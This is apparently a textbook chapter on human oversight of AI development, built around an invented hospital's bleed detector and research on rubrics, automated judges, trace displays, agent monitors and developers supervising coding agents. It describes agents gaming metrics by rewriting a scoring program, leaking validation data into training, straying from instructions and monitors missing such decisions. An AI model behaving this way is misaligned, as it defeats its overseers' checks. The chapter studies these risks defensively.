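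The developers first hoped to record real consultations, but this would have endangered the trust between consultants and instructors. They then staged conversations with four participants, which produced too little material and took too long to clean. Next, they built a simulated instructor that asked questions, and paid 18 experts by the hour to type replies. This produced over 130 dialogues, still too few for training. The team therefore used software to generate 1,000 artificial dialogues modelled on the experts' dialogues, which made the experts' influence on the chatbot rather indirect. The team had no time to evaluate the artificial dialogues before training.

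The experts also had reservations. The simulated instructor repeated itself, and one expert could manage only two or three conversations at a time. The same expert was uneasy about giving professional "tips and tricks" to a system that might take over the job. Others trusted the project because their own university ran it, and would have been less willing to help a company.

Szymanski and colleagues recommend tools that capture experts' reasoning as well as their answers, for example by letting them think aloud. They also recommend teaching experts enough about AI to understand their task, recognising that their jobs are changing, and telling them explicitly how the team will use their knowledge. This advice seems sensible, but the study covered one team at one institution and ended before deployment, so it can't show that following the advice leads to a better product.

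### Writing a rubric

A rubric is a written list of criteria by which people or software judge outputs. It lets them apply an expert's standards when the expert is busy. The bleed detector hardly needs one, because a scan either shows a bleed or doesn't. A rubric would be more useful if the hospital added a language model that drafts a two-sentence note for the radiologist about each suspicious scan. "Accurate and helpful" would be too vague a criterion, since two radiologists could apply it to the same note and disagree. The criteria below are specific enough to apply.

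| Criterion | Example of a pass | Example of a failure | Consequence of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | "Left frontal" for blood on the left | The note names the wrong side | Blocks release |
| Certainty | "Possible bleed" at a moderate probability | The note presents the bleed as certain | Blocks release if it happens in more than 1% of notes |
| Scope | The note describes only the suspected bleed | "No other abnormality", which the detector never checked | Blocks release |
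| Length | Two sentences | Five sentences | Developers fix it in the next version |

To write such a rubric, the neuroradiologist and a colleague could each grade twenty notes as good or bad and give a reason for every bad grade. A developer would then group the reasons into criteria, which the two experts would apply separately to twenty new notes. Where they disagree, the wording of the criteria needs revising, as with label guidelines. The last column matters because it commits the hospital to a response before anyone knows the results.

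The teaching chatbot's developers worked in the opposite order. They drafted criteria from published advice, then asked experts to improve them in three ninety-minute workshops with two experts each. Several experts struggled to remember whether they were evaluating the chatbot or the criteria. They also couldn't change a criterion and immediately see how the scores changed, so they made only minor edits. One expert suggested editing the criteria live, which would probably have helped.

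### Why the criteria shift

Experts can't write a complete rubric in advance, because they think of some faults only when they see them. Few radiologists would think to forbid the phrase "no other abnormality" before reading a note that contained it. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) call this criteria drift in *Who Validates the Validators?*. They watched nine practitioners use a tool that suggests criteria, has the user grade some outputs, and selects the automatic checks that best match the grades. The participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading also changed their criteria, and some revised their earlier grades. One participant thought the tool should make everybody look at twenty examples first.

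Shankar and colleagues conclude that it is impossible to determine the criteria completely before people have judged outputs. Their study of nine people, who each spent up to forty minutes on one tool, can't establish that for every task, but it gives a team good reason to schedule revisions. *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025) extends the idea by having users refine the policy that the model should follow as well as the criteria for judging its outputs. At the hospital, the product owner might decide after reading fifty notes that the tool shouldn't write notes about low-probability scans at all. This new requirement belongs in the requirements sheet, and the neuroradiologist should regrade earlier notes under it.

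Experts can also change their grades while their criteria stay the same. In Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, 63 researchers at Duke University rated research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. One idea appeared in both rounds, and their ratings of it were only moderately consistent, with an intraclass correlation of 0.59, where 1 would mean identical ratings. The importance they gave to qualities such as originality and clarity stayed stable. The average rating rose by 0.44 points out of ten, which could be chance, so much of this "drift" may be ordinary inconsistency.

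Between the rounds, Zhang and colleagues tuned an automatic evaluator to the first ratings and used it to choose ideas for the second. The chosen ideas seemed better until the researchers corrected for the change in people's ratings of the repeated idea. This suggests that the apparent improvement may have come from the raters, but the evidence is limited. The correction relies on a single noisy rating per person and round, and on average almost half of the ideas were the same in both rounds, so a real improvement would have been hard to detect. The hospital can check for a similar change with little extra work by mixing ten old notes into every grading session. If the old notes' grades rise, an apparent improvement in the new notes may come from the graders.

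### Checking an automated judge

Grading every output by hand soon becomes too much work. The teaching consultants found it tedious to read whole conversations and justify each rating, so the developers took over the manual grading. They also used an automated judge, a language model that grades another model's outputs against a rubric. The developers adjusted the judge's instructions until its rankings came closer to people's, but its scores still sometimes changed when they added unrelated material to its instructions.

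Shankar and colleagues used two measures that suit such a judge: coverage, the share of bad outputs it rejects, and the false failure rate, the share of good outputs it rejects. The automatic checks that their tool selected, some of them language-model judges, caught only a third of the bad outputs from software that summarised doctor-patient conversations, and rejected 10% of the good ones. For product descriptions, the checks caught 73% of the bad outputs but rejected 39% of the good ones. Newer models may well do better, but a team has to test its own judge on its own task.

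For the hospital's notes, the procedure could work as follows. Two radiologists grade 400 notes independently and settle their differences. The developers use half of the notes to improve the judge's instructions and keep the other half hidden until they have finished. Suppose the hidden half contains 40 bad notes and 160 good ones:

| | Judge fails the note | Judge passes the note | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
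| Radiologists: bad | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Radiologists: good | 16 | 144 | 160 |

The judge's verdicts match the radiologists' on 174 of 200 notes, or 87%, but a judge that passed every note would match on 80%. Coverage, the share of bad notes that the judge fails, is more informative. It is 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 60% to 86%. The false failure rate, the share of good notes that the judge fails, is 10%. If 5% of notes in daily use are bad, the judge would fail about 133 of every 1,000 notes, most of them wrongly, and would pass about 12 bad ones.

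The hospital can accept the 12 notes if they are only too long, but not if they name the wrong side of the head. The developers should therefore calculate coverage separately for each criterion and have people assess any criterion on which the judge is weak. They should check again whenever the rubric, the judge or the model that writes the notes changes.

The chatbot's developers also considered dropping criteria on which most scores were perfect, since these didn't distinguish between the models they were comparing. That is reasonable when choosing between two models, but the hospital should keep such criteria for release decisions. Even if both current versions always name the correct side, the next version may get it wrong.

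### When results don't tell the team what to change

Even when a score is trustworthy, developers may not know what to do next. In *Results-Actionability Gap*, Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) found this problem in 17 of 19 interviews with people who build products on language models.

One cause is that feedback often describes an overall impression. One tester fairly complained that a chatbot was patronising, but the team couldn't tell whether to change its instructions, its persona or the length of its replies. Another cause is that these products have many interacting parts. A low score may come from the model, the documents that the software retrieved, or a combination of settings. One practitioner described getting a score of 4.6 out of ten and having no way to know why.

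The organisation can also be at fault. One interviewee asked what her team would do if only half of the product's answers were properly grounded in the customer's documents. The developers offered to monitor trends, but nobody would say whether a bad score would lead them to withdraw the product. A better metric wouldn't have solved this, because nobody was responsible for deciding whether to withdraw it.

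Van der Maden and colleagues suggest three remedies, based partly on what successful teams did. The first is to plan the evaluation while designing the product, and to note for each part how it is most likely to fail, how the team would detect the failure and what it could adjust. The second is to keep a shared log of observations and ask experts whether an output failed and why. The third is to change one thing at a time and record the effect.

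The last remedy is the most practical, but it can miss faults caused by a combination of changes. If a new way of preparing images causes a problem only when combined with a new alarm threshold, reversing either change will appear to fix it, and the developers may blame the wrong one. They should test all four combinations of old and new settings. None of the remedies has been tested in a controlled study, and the interviews record what people said they did.

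Twelve of the practitioners relied on informal first impressions, which they called "vibe checks". Van der Maden and colleagues argue that these checks may be a necessary response to unpredictable models rather than a stopgap until better metrics arrive. They are right that a person can notice a fault that no metric covers. But a few impressions can't show how common the fault is, so the hospital should use them to find new criteria and then count failures on a proper sample.

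### Datasheets and model cards

The people who decide on release usually haven't taken part in the evaluation, so they depend on written records. A datasheet explains where a dataset's examples came from, who labelled them and under which rules, whom the data leave out, and which uses the data don't suit. A model card describes a trained model, including its purpose, test results for relevant groups and known weaknesses. At the hospital, the lead developer would write the datasheet with the neuroradiologist before testing and complete the model card afterwards.

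Nahar and Lewis recommend model cards and the similar FactSheets format as a starting point for documenting requirements and models. Their interviews give stronger evidence that documentation is needed than that it helps. Existing documentation was almost never enough for developers to understand their data, and teams often told hired data collectors what they expected without writing it down. Five years later, six of the 19 practitioners in van der Maden and colleagues' study described writing down their evaluation methods for others to use. One interviewee's team had made cards that standardised the definitions of its metrics, but the interviewee said that people aren't used to documenting things.

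This is weak evidence that teams use such documents, and neither study tested whether a model card leads to better decisions. The hospital can run a small test of its own by having the clinical safety officer read the card without help and say for which patients this version is worse than the current one, what has changed, and what result should make her withdraw it. If she can't, the lead developer has to rewrite the card before the release meeting.

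### From evaluation to release

Suppose the agent has produced a version of the bleed detector that looks better than the current one. The final test has 2,000 scans, 400 of them with a bleed. Accuracy rises from 89.9% to 91.3%, and false alarms among the 1,600 clear scans fall from 160 to 144. The requirements sheet lists patients with earlier brain surgery as a group to check, so the model card also breaks down the missed bleeds:

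| | Bleeds in the test | Missed by the current version | Missed by the new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with earlier brain surgery | 40 | 6 (15%) | 12 (30%) |
| All other patients | 360 | 36 (10%) | 18 (5%) |
| Total | 400 | 42 (10.5%) | 30 (7.5%) |

The average doesn't show the problem because surgery patients account for only a tenth of the bleeds. The new version's overall miss rate is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 30% = 7.5%, so the improvement for other patients outweighs the doubled miss rate for surgery patients.

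The product owner has a serious argument for release, since the new version would miss 12 fewer bleeds overall. She could add that the increase in missed bleeds among surgery patients may be due to chance. Suppose that, among these patients, the new version misses eight bleeds that the current one finds and finds two that the current one misses. If both versions were equally good for these patients, a split at least this uneven would occur about 11% of the time.

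The clinical safety officer should still block the release. The hospital agreed, before anyone saw these results, that the miss rate must not rise in any listed group. A small test can't prove that the new version is worse for surgery patients, but it also gives no reason to think it is safe for them, and they would bear the risk if the product owner guessed wrong. Other patients go without a better tool while the current version stays in use, which is a reason to investigate quickly.

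All five people at the release meeting need to see the table by patient group, and the lead developer shouldn't be able to replace it with the average. The product owner decides whether to release the new version, but the safety officer and the compliance officer can each block it. The safety officer can already withdraw a dangerous version at any hour, so it makes sense that they can also prevent its release. If the product owner disagrees with a block, she can take the dispute to the medical director, and the current version stays in use until the director decides in writing. The release record contains the table, the decision, any objection and the names. The agent has no vote, and neither does the lead developer, who might be tempted to defend months of work.

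The hospital may be able to avoid choosing between the two groups by using the current version for surgery patients and the new one for everyone else. In this test, that would reduce the misses to 6 + 18 = 24, fewer than with either version alone. But the software would need each patient's surgical history, and an unconscious patient may arrive without records. The developers would have to decide how to handle such cases and test the combination as a new version.

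Meanwhile, the neuroradiologist reads the eight newly missed scans. She might find that most show metal clips, which cause bright streaks in the image. The lead developer then looks through the agent's accepted changes, finds one that darkens very bright areas before the scans reach the model, and retrains the model without it. If the misses among surgery patients fall back to about six, he has probably found the cause.

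However, he used these 40 bleeds to help choose the repair, so the neuroradiologist should refuse to evaluate the repaired version until the hospital has new scans from surgery patients.

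## Designing the displays and controls people work through

The neuroradiologist can refuse a test result by saying so at a meeting. Between meetings, people at the invented hospital rely on screens to see what the agent and the bleed detector are doing, and on buttons and forms to change it. Poor design can undermine carefully defined roles, because a person with full authority to stop a system may press a button that doesn't stop it.

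### Affordances, hidden and false

An affordance is an action that a design makes possible for a particular person. The psychologist James Gibson coined the term and developed it in *The Ecological Approach to Visual Perception* (1979) to describe what surroundings offer an animal. A knee-high ledge affords sitting to an adult but not to a baby, whether or not the adult notices it. A typed command that ends a training run affords stopping the run to the hospital's lead developer, who has an account on the computing cluster, but not to the clinical safety officer, who has no account.

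Donald Norman brought the term "affordance" into design with *The Psychology of Everyday Things* (1988). He was interested in whether people can tell what an object lets them do. People expect to pull a door that has a handle, so the handle misleads them if they have to push. For a designer, an action is nearly worthless if users can't tell it is possible.

In *Technology Affordances* (1991), William Gaver distinguished between the actions that are possible and the signs that suggest them. With a hidden affordance, an action is possible but nothing suggests it. For example, the imaging software may let the safety officer restore last month's version of the detector, but only from a maintenance menu she has never opened. With a false affordance, the signs suggest an action that isn't possible.

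A stop button can easily become a false affordance. Suppose the lead developer notices one evening that the agent is training on scans that the compliance officer hasn't approved. He presses "Stop", and the dashboard changes to "Stopped". The button has ended the agent's own program, but twelve training jobs that the agent had already sent to the cluster are waiting in a separate queue, and they run one after another during the night. He would have been better off without the button, because he would have phoned the cluster's administrator instead.

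To fix this, the developers should make the button cancel running and queued jobs and block new ones. The dashboard should also base its status on the cluster's job counts ("0 running, 0 queued") rather than on the click. Before anyone relies on the button, a developer should test it with a full queue and count the jobs still running.

### What people need to monitor and intervene

Gaube and colleagues describe monitoring as a search for cues that continues until the overseer has enough evidence to act. The overseer must get the relevant information in time, notice it and interpret it correctly. One version of the detector, for example, missed more bleeds in patients with earlier brain surgery. The safety officer can learn of this only if the test records include surgical history. She may not notice the figure for these patients if it is one of sixty on a page, and she may misinterpret it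 if the page doesn't show that it breaks a limit in the requirements sheet.

Designers have to find out which of these preconditions is missing, because fixing one can make another worse. Adding figures to the page helps if the information wasn't there, but it makes the other figures harder to notice.

To intervene, an overseer needs authority, skill, willingness, an accurate picture of the situation and, if several people share the work, coordination. The action must also be feasible, meaning that it is available at the time, it addresses the risk and its drawbacks are acceptable. The safety officer is allowed to withdraw the tool at any hour, but if this also takes the radiologists' reading list offline for an hour, she will hesitate on a busy night.

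The table below turns the preconditions into five actions for the hospital's staff: seeing, understanding, steering, stopping and undoing. Information must be available and noticeable for staff to see it, and they must interpret it correctly to understand it. The last three actions are ways to intervene. The overseer here is the clinical safety officer.

| Action | Developer | Annotator | Domain expert | Overseer |
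|---|---|---|---|---|
| See | Every run with its change, score and cost, including queued jobs | The current guidelines beside the scan | Scans on which the old and new versions disagree | Every case in which a radiologist disagreed with the tool, and the version in use |
| Understand | Each score next to the usual variation between identical runs | Hard cases with the right answer and the reason | Follow-up scans, and how the developers chose the test scans | Misses by patient group, next to the agreed limits |
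| Steer | Change the objective or the list of blocked ideas | Mark a scan as unclear and ask a question | Revise a labelling rule or add a hard case | Request retraining or a reread of more scans |
| Stop | Cancel running and queued jobs together | Put a batch on hold if the guidelines don't fit it | Refuse a test that can't answer the medical question | Withdraw the tool from any hospital computer |
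| Undo | Restore the code and model from before any accepted change | Reopen their own labels until training starts | Correct a label and list the versions that learned from it | Reinstall the previous version and list the unread scans that the withdrawn one ranked low |

Designers can easily leave the annotator's column almost empty, since labelling software strictly needs only a way to enter labels. Undoing is the hardest action to add later because it depends on other people's records. The neuroradiologist can correct a label in seconds, but the correction achieves little if the developers never recorded which model versions were trained on the original label.

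### What AutoML users lacked

Earlier tools left out several of these actions. For *Whither AutoML?* (2021), Doris Xin and colleagues interviewed AutoML users ranging from hobbyists to industry researchers and concluded that designers should aim for a partnership between user and tool instead of full automation. *AutoML in the Wild* (2023) reports interviews with 19 users, whose main difficulties were adapting the tools to their needs, seeing how the tools worked and keeping data private. The users worked around some of these limits and decided case by case whether to use AutoML at all. Choosing not to use it was their most dependable form of control, because they lacked good ways to understand and steer the tools.

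Agents make steering easier because users can ask for changes in ordinary language, but they also give users more to see and understand.

### The case that agents push people out of the loop

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that designers build displays around the agent's processing and neglect the attention and memory of the people watching. Their position paper draws on earlier research and presents no new data.

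They begin with the user, who wants to get a task done but also has to supervise the agent doing it. Too many requests for permission lead to careless approvals. The agent also produces plans, reasoning and messages faster than anyone can read them, and to judge a single request, the user has to remember the agent's goal, its plan and what it has already done. People under this kind of load tend to accept a machine's suggestion, especially if they see it before forming their own view.

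Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's point about lost skills to people who supervise agents, and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". The agents could get worse too if developers treat approvals as a sign of success and train later agents on them, because tired reviewers would in effect reward confident plans that are easy to skim.

The claims about attention are the easiest to test, because such effects should appear within an hour of use.

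### What people find in an agent's trace

Many agents display a trace, a record of their planned steps, actions and reasons, often with screenshots. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people use traces to find errors made by Magentic-UI, an agent that carries out tasks on the web. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company with some experience of agents.

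In the opening study, participants gave the agent several tasks and could step in at any time. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Participant and agent got the wrong answer in 10 of 12 completed attempts. The most common fault, which occurred six times, was that the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none reached the right answer. Another participant saw that the agent wasn't using the official website and trusted it anyway. Participants found the trace long and repetitive, and many looked mainly at the final result.

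The researchers then tried three shorter displays on finished tasks. One was a flowchart of the agent's steps, and another was a short text with links to screenshots. The third, a "specification", listed the agent's assumptions and the task's requirements, with a tick beside each requirement the agent had met. Participants caught 9 of 23 wrong answers with the flowchart, 12 with the linked text and 15 with the specification. The comparison is rough because each display came with different tasks. Participants also took longest with the specification, about nine minutes per wrong answer, compared with seven for the flowchart and five for the linked text.

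Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart encourages this mistake because it can show that the agent opened the right page and added up the prices, but not that it read the wrong price.

For the final study, the researchers linked the specification to the full trace and compared this display with the ordinary trace. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with each display, and half of the answers were wrong. Correct judgements rose only from 35 of 48 with the ordinary trace to 37 of 48 with the new display. The paper's averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either display. They caught errors faster with the new one, in 230 seconds on average instead of 271, but the 95% confidence interval for this effect includes zero. When they missed an error, they were more confident with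 the new display, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6.

The ticks may have contributed to this false confidence. The researchers added them by hand but followed the agent's own account, so they also ticked requirements that the trace wrongly recorded as met, which made the agent's mistakes more convincing.

These results support the claim that current displays don't give people what they need. They also bear on the objection that better tools will solve the problem, to which Mitchell and colleagues reply that better tools are necessary but not sufficient. Participants found one display easier to navigate but were no better at detecting errors with it. However, the study was too small to rule out a worthwhile improvement. Participants could also look things up in a browser, and many did the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference between the displays.

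Another objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Several participants expected to learn with practice where to focus their checks, but hour-long sessions are too short to show whether they were right.

People may still need to do this kind of checking when agents are better aligned, although some expect otherwise. In the aquarium task, the ticket price varied from day to day, and the three participants who noticed wanted to use different figures: the average, the highest and the weekend price. Even a flawless agent would have had to ask which price to use, or at least state its assumption clearly.

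The hospital can list assumptions without the ticks. The agent's morning report could begin with statements such as "counted scans without a radiologist's report as clear". It should also list what the agent looked for and didn't find, which participants in the trace studies wanted to know. "No bleeds in children under two in the test scans" is more useful than an empty row.

### Choosing which decisions to show

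If people can't read everything, software could choose what they read. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tests how well language models can pick out the decisions in an agent's work that a person should check. Its benchmark, AgentMonBench, has three parts with 100 examples each, all from software development.

One part uses real sessions in which a user later objected to something the agent had done. Given only the record up to the objection, the model has to name the decision the user should have checked and point to the evidence. In another part, the researchers changed five documented behaviours in a program while keeping all existing tests passing. In the remaining part, they removed requirements from a program's documentation, and the model has to find the decisions in the code that the documentation no longer covers.

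Sun and colleagues also built a method for organising a session's record before a model reads it. The method splits the record into numbered pieces and groups each request with the actions and response that followed. It then gathers the groups that belong to the same task and separates current work from earlier work. It uses fixed rules for all of these steps, without a language model.

In the real sessions, all eight models cited at least one correct piece of evidence more often when the record was organised. Their success rates ranged from 34% to 55% with the ordinary record and from 37% to 61% with the organised one. Long records were difficult for the models as well as for people. For three of the models, the average success rate with the ordinary record fell from 67% in the shortest third of sessions to 42% in the longest third. Organising the record raised the rate for the longest sessions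 by 11 percentage points.

The behaviour changes that passed all the tests resemble a danger at the hospital. The agent could rewrite the scoring program so that a bleed counts as found if the detector marks any part of the scan, even the wrong side. The program would still run, and the score would go up. The best model scored 0.73 out of 1 for explaining such changes, but the task specified that there were exactly five, whereas a real monitor wouldn't know whether there were any.

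The real sessions have a similar limitation. The models were told that each one contained a decision worth checking, so the main scores don't measure false alarms, which use up the attention a monitor is supposed to save. The target was also always a decision that a user had objected to, so the benchmark omits harmful decisions that users never noticed, which are the ones people most need help with.

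The benchmark also did not test whether flagged decisions help people. Sun and colleagues added a review step based on their method to a coding agent and described five research tasks. In one, the agent had put samples derived from the validation data into the training data, which produced an apparent gain. The agent disclosed the problem in all five tasks with the review step and in none without it. The researchers selected these five cases, which can show that the review step can work but not how often it would.

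In a hypothetical example, the lead developer's agent makes 60 decisions a night, five of which deserve his attention. Reading all 60 at two minutes each would take two hours, but he has only half an hour. Such a monitor flags three of the important decisions and six harmless ones, which he can read in 18 minutes. He should spend the remaining 12 minutes reading six of the 51 unflagged decisions at random, because he can't discover what the monitor misses by reading only what it flags. He has only about a 22% chance of finding at least one of the two missed decisions that night. Over 20 such nights, however, he would expect to find four or five, enough to learn what kinds of decision the monitor overlooks.

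### Keeping the work worth doing

Someone also has to keep reading such reports every week. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. The tutors' job included reviewing anonymised conversations between 159 students and an AI learning assistant and commenting on how the assistant should have behaved. They had to comment on at least five conversations a week, a minimum that would have left most of the 2,493 interactions unread.

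The tutors found the workload manageable and had enough freedom in how they did it. But they thought the task was repetitive and doubted that it changed anything. Their comments had no effect on the assistant for the first two months, because the lecturer wanted to assess the quality of the comments before applying them.

In week 9, the researchers gave the tutors an interface with a filter for choosing conversations, a way to save them for later, and a page for sharing them with other tutors. The tutors could also message students and receive feedback on their comments. At the same time, the researchers used these comments to revise the assistant's instructions, telling it to explain less and give away less in its hints.

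The tutors valued the filter and the sharing page most. Seven of the eight reported a greater sense of mastery afterwards, and the other reported no change. But the tutors still weren't sure that their comments mattered. Seven rated their connection to other people no higher than before, although several praised the sharing page for creating a sense of community. The study involved eight people, about three weeks of use and several changes at once, so it can't show which feature caused which effect, but it is better evidence about what the work was like.

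Faas and colleagues conclude that an interface can't give people a sense of impact if nobody acts on what they report. An interface also can't settle what the system ought to do. The tutors' comments contradicted each other, and one tutor noticed that they had treated something as a problem in one chat and seen it the opposite way in another. A display can reveal such disagreements, but someone has to set the standard, as the hospital's product owner does when she decides whether old bleeds count.

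The hospital could tell people what happened to their reports. A radiologist who reports a missed bleed might later read that the neuroradiologist has added a labelling rule and that the next version of the model finds the bleed. The hospital should be more careful with the filter that lets people choose their own cases, because they will tend to choose interesting ones and a serious fault may appear mainly in dull ones. The safety officer could choose half of her cases and let software pick the rest at random.

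The tutor study is the only one of these three long enough to provide any evidence on whether oversight wears people down. It recorded boredom, and the tutors mentioned the task less and less in their weekly meetings, but nobody measured whether they missed more errors. The claim that overseeing agents damages the ability to oversee them therefore remains an inference, mainly from research on other automation and on using AI for other work. For example, Mitchell and colleagues cite initial evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, which is a rather different activity from checking an agent's work.

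### The limits of explanations

Explanations may help people understand a decision without reading the whole record, but according to Gaube and colleagues, research shows that neither explanations nor transparency guarantees that people will understand a system or intervene reliably. Explanations also take effort to read and can bias people towards the system's judgement, as Ghai and colleagues found with annotators. According to Mitchell and colleagues, an agent's stated reasoning may also differ from what drove its action. In the trace studies, some participants accepted wrong answers because the display showed evidence supporting them.

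An explanation is more useful if the reader can check it against something the agent didn't write. Suppose the agent reports that a new version is better because it copes with blurred scans. The report should link to ten of those scans and to the score on blurred scans, calculated by test software that the agent can't change. If that score hasn't improved, the explanation is wrong.

### Slowing people down on purpose

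Mitchell and colleagues also recommend deliberate friction, in which the software asks people to think before they continue. For example, it can have them record their own judgement before seeing the agent's, ask what evidence would change their mind, or offer several options instead of one proposal to accept or reject. Some participants in the trace studies asked for this last change because they wanted to suggest an alternative when the agent requested approval.

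At the hospital, a radiologist on duty can't easily form a view of a scan before learning what the tool found, because the scan's place at the top of the list reveals it. But the software can hide the tool's result from the neuroradiologist when she rereads the monthly sample. This takes no time in the emergency department and gives the safety officer a judgement that the tool hasn't influenced.

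Friction takes time and attention, and Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge early evidence that users may prefer systems without it. If the software asked the lead developer to justify every training run, he would soon paste in the same answer each time. The hospital should save such questions for releases, which happen about four times a year.

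## Supervising the running system and reviewing its work

The invented hospital rarely releases a new version, but its agent works every night. The lead developer has to decide what it may try, how closely to watch it and how much of its output to read. Software developers who use coding agents make similar decisions. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, 2026) interviewed 17 of them and found four forms of oversight: setting limits beforehand, planning with the agent, monitoring it while it runs, and reviewing its work afterwards.

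Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the three researchers. Developers at other companies hesitated to take part, partly because of confidentiality agreements. The four forms also partly reflect the interview questions, which asked what people did before, during and after a run. In July and August 2025, when the study took place, participants working on production software usually gave agents small tasks that took a minute or less. The study is a good source on what makes supervision difficult, but it doesn't measure how common each difficulty is, and it provides little evidence about agents that run unattended all night.

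### Setting limits beforehand

Before giving the agent a task, a developer chooses which actions it may take without asking, lists those it may never take, and writes an instruction file that explains the project. When the agent fails in a new way, the developer adds a rule. One participant considered the instruction file his most important asset and revised it constantly. Another kept a list of things the agent must never delete, and others used the default settings.

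Several participants still felt they had little control. The agent sometimes didn't follow its instructions and strayed from the task. One developer used an agent that another team had set up, and he didn't think his own team could choose the language model. Participants also didn't know what happened to the data they gave the agent, which could include customers' data.

An agent can break a written instruction. If the hospital's instruction file includes a rule to leave the final test scans alone, the agent will probably comply, but it can still open them unless the lead developer removes its access to the folder. The hospital should therefore use access rights for prohibitions and written instructions for preferences, such as which kinds of change to try first. The lead developer can check a prohibition by logging in with the agent's account and trying to open the folder.

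### Planning with the agent

The developer describes the goal, the agent drafts a plan, and the developer questions and corrects it. Participants also divided large tasks into parts that they could test separately. If the agent still misunderstood, some wrote the crucial lines of code themselves and had it write the rest. One participant learned not to leave an agent unsupervised on a whole project after it made an important technical decision, lost track of it hours later and made a different one, which left him with parts that didn't fit together.

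The main difficulty is knowing how much to specify. Experienced developers take requirements such as security and speed for granted, but an agent may overlook them unless someone writes them down. One participant compared this to asking for a route from X to Y with a break at T. The agent writes software that always stops at T, but the developer wanted a setting for how long to stop. A fuller description prevents such mistakes, but it can take longer to write than doing the work would, and developers don't always know in advance when it will.

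Suppose the hospital's agent has to improve how the detector handles blurred scans. The lead developer could ask for a one-page plan that states what the agent will change, which scans it will use, what it assumes, and which result would make it give up the idea. The neuroradiologist needs to read only the part about the scans. She might notice that the agent assumed every scan marked "repeat" was blurred, although doctors also repeat scans to see whether a bleed has grown. This mistake takes a minute to correct before the run, but could take days if someone discovers it in the results.

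### Monitoring while the agent works

Participants rarely watched an agent at work, and most never chose to read its reasoning. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that participants had little need to, because the tasks were small and quick. When they did look, they glanced at the log to see whether the agent was roughly following its stated plan. Some relied on indirect signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run. One participant had noticed that after half an hour to an hour, the agent started doing things he hadn't asked for.

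Intervening was also difficult. Participants could pause the agent and correct it, but this didn't reliably work. One participant preferred to stop it, rewrite his request and start again. The agent's explanations were of limited help because they sounded equally confident whether they were right or wrong.

Glancing at a log won't work for an eight-hour run at night, and a fuller trace would probably not help much, given how many errors people miss with such displays. The hospital can have software watch for a few signs instead:

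- a run takes more than twice the expected time
- the agent keeps requesting something it may not have
- it changes files that the plan doesn't mention
- a score improves by more than any earlier change has achieved.

The last sign is easy to forget because it looks like good news. When an alarm goes off, the software should pause the run and save the logs before anyone restarts it, since a restart may overwrite them.

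### Reviewing afterwards

Participants talked most about review. One said he reviewed the agent's code as he would a colleague's, starting with an overview of the changed files, then moving on to the important parts and finally fixing details. How much of the code participants read depended on what it was for. One who worked on production software approved every line, because colleagues relied on him to know exactly what the code did. For prototypes, some let the agent make any changes.

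Reviewing an agent's code is hard because the reviewer hasn't gone through the thinking that produced it. One participant spent quite a bit of time changing a font size because she first had to understand code she hadn't written. When the agent fixes a fault, it may also alter other parts of the program, so developers felt they had to review everything again.

People may also lose some of the understanding that review requires. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin on developers learning a new programming library. Using AI made the developers worse at understanding the concepts, reading code and finding faults, and on average it didn't make them significantly faster. These results apply most directly to people learning something new, but a reviewer is in much the same situation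 whenever an agent uses an unfamiliar method.

### Four shortcuts and when they mislead

Participants coped with the volume by taking shortcuts. The first was to treat the plan as proof of what the agent did. Reading a plan is much quicker than reading code, and it may be enough if the agent follows the plan and the plan leaves little open. But suppose a plan includes the step "remove duplicate scans", and the agent removes every second scan of the same patient, including follow-up scans that show a bleed growing. The lead developer could read both the plan and the agent's summary without noticing the mistake. A count of the removed scans would probably alert him, because true duplicates are rare.

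Many participants also relied on passing tests. One argued that nobody would have to read the code if people could guarantee that the tests captured every requirement. The reasoning is sound, but such a guarantee is very hard to give. Tests don't check requirements that nobody wrote down, such as finding thin bleeds. If the agent writes both the program and the tests, it can build the same misunderstanding into both. People should at least approve the tests, and the agent shouldn't be able to change them afterwards.

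Skimming is good for finding things that are missing or out of place. Before submitting code, one participant read the names of all the functions (named pieces of a program) and asked the agent about any that seemed unnecessary. However, skimming is a poor way to find a small mistake in a plausible line. If the agent sets the detector's alarm threshold to 0.5 instead of 0.05, the line looks normal, but the detector fails to flag many bleeds. Another participant had the agent draw a diagram of how data moved through the program. Such a diagram helps with large changes, but it may be wrong if the agent has misunderstood the program.

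The riskiest shortcut is to trust the agent in an unfamiliar field, because the reviewer is least able to notice mistakes there. One participant had released a feature in a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier. He had reviewed every line, and "they looked legit". Another gave the same request to two agents and felt more confident if they agreed. Agreement is some evidence, but two agents can be wrong in the same way, as the hospital's trainees were about thin bleeds. Asking someone who knows the field would be safer, even if they have only ten minutes.

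Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. They are right that nobody can read everything, but they didn't measure how many faults the shortcuts let through. Until someone does, it makes sense to use a shortcut only where a mistake would soon be noticed and easy to correct.

### Approval and interruption at scale

Usage records cover far more people than interviews can. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses millions of interactions, including sessions with the company's coding agent, Claude Code. By default, Claude Code asks for permission before each action, but users can let it approve everything automatically. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions used it in over 40%.

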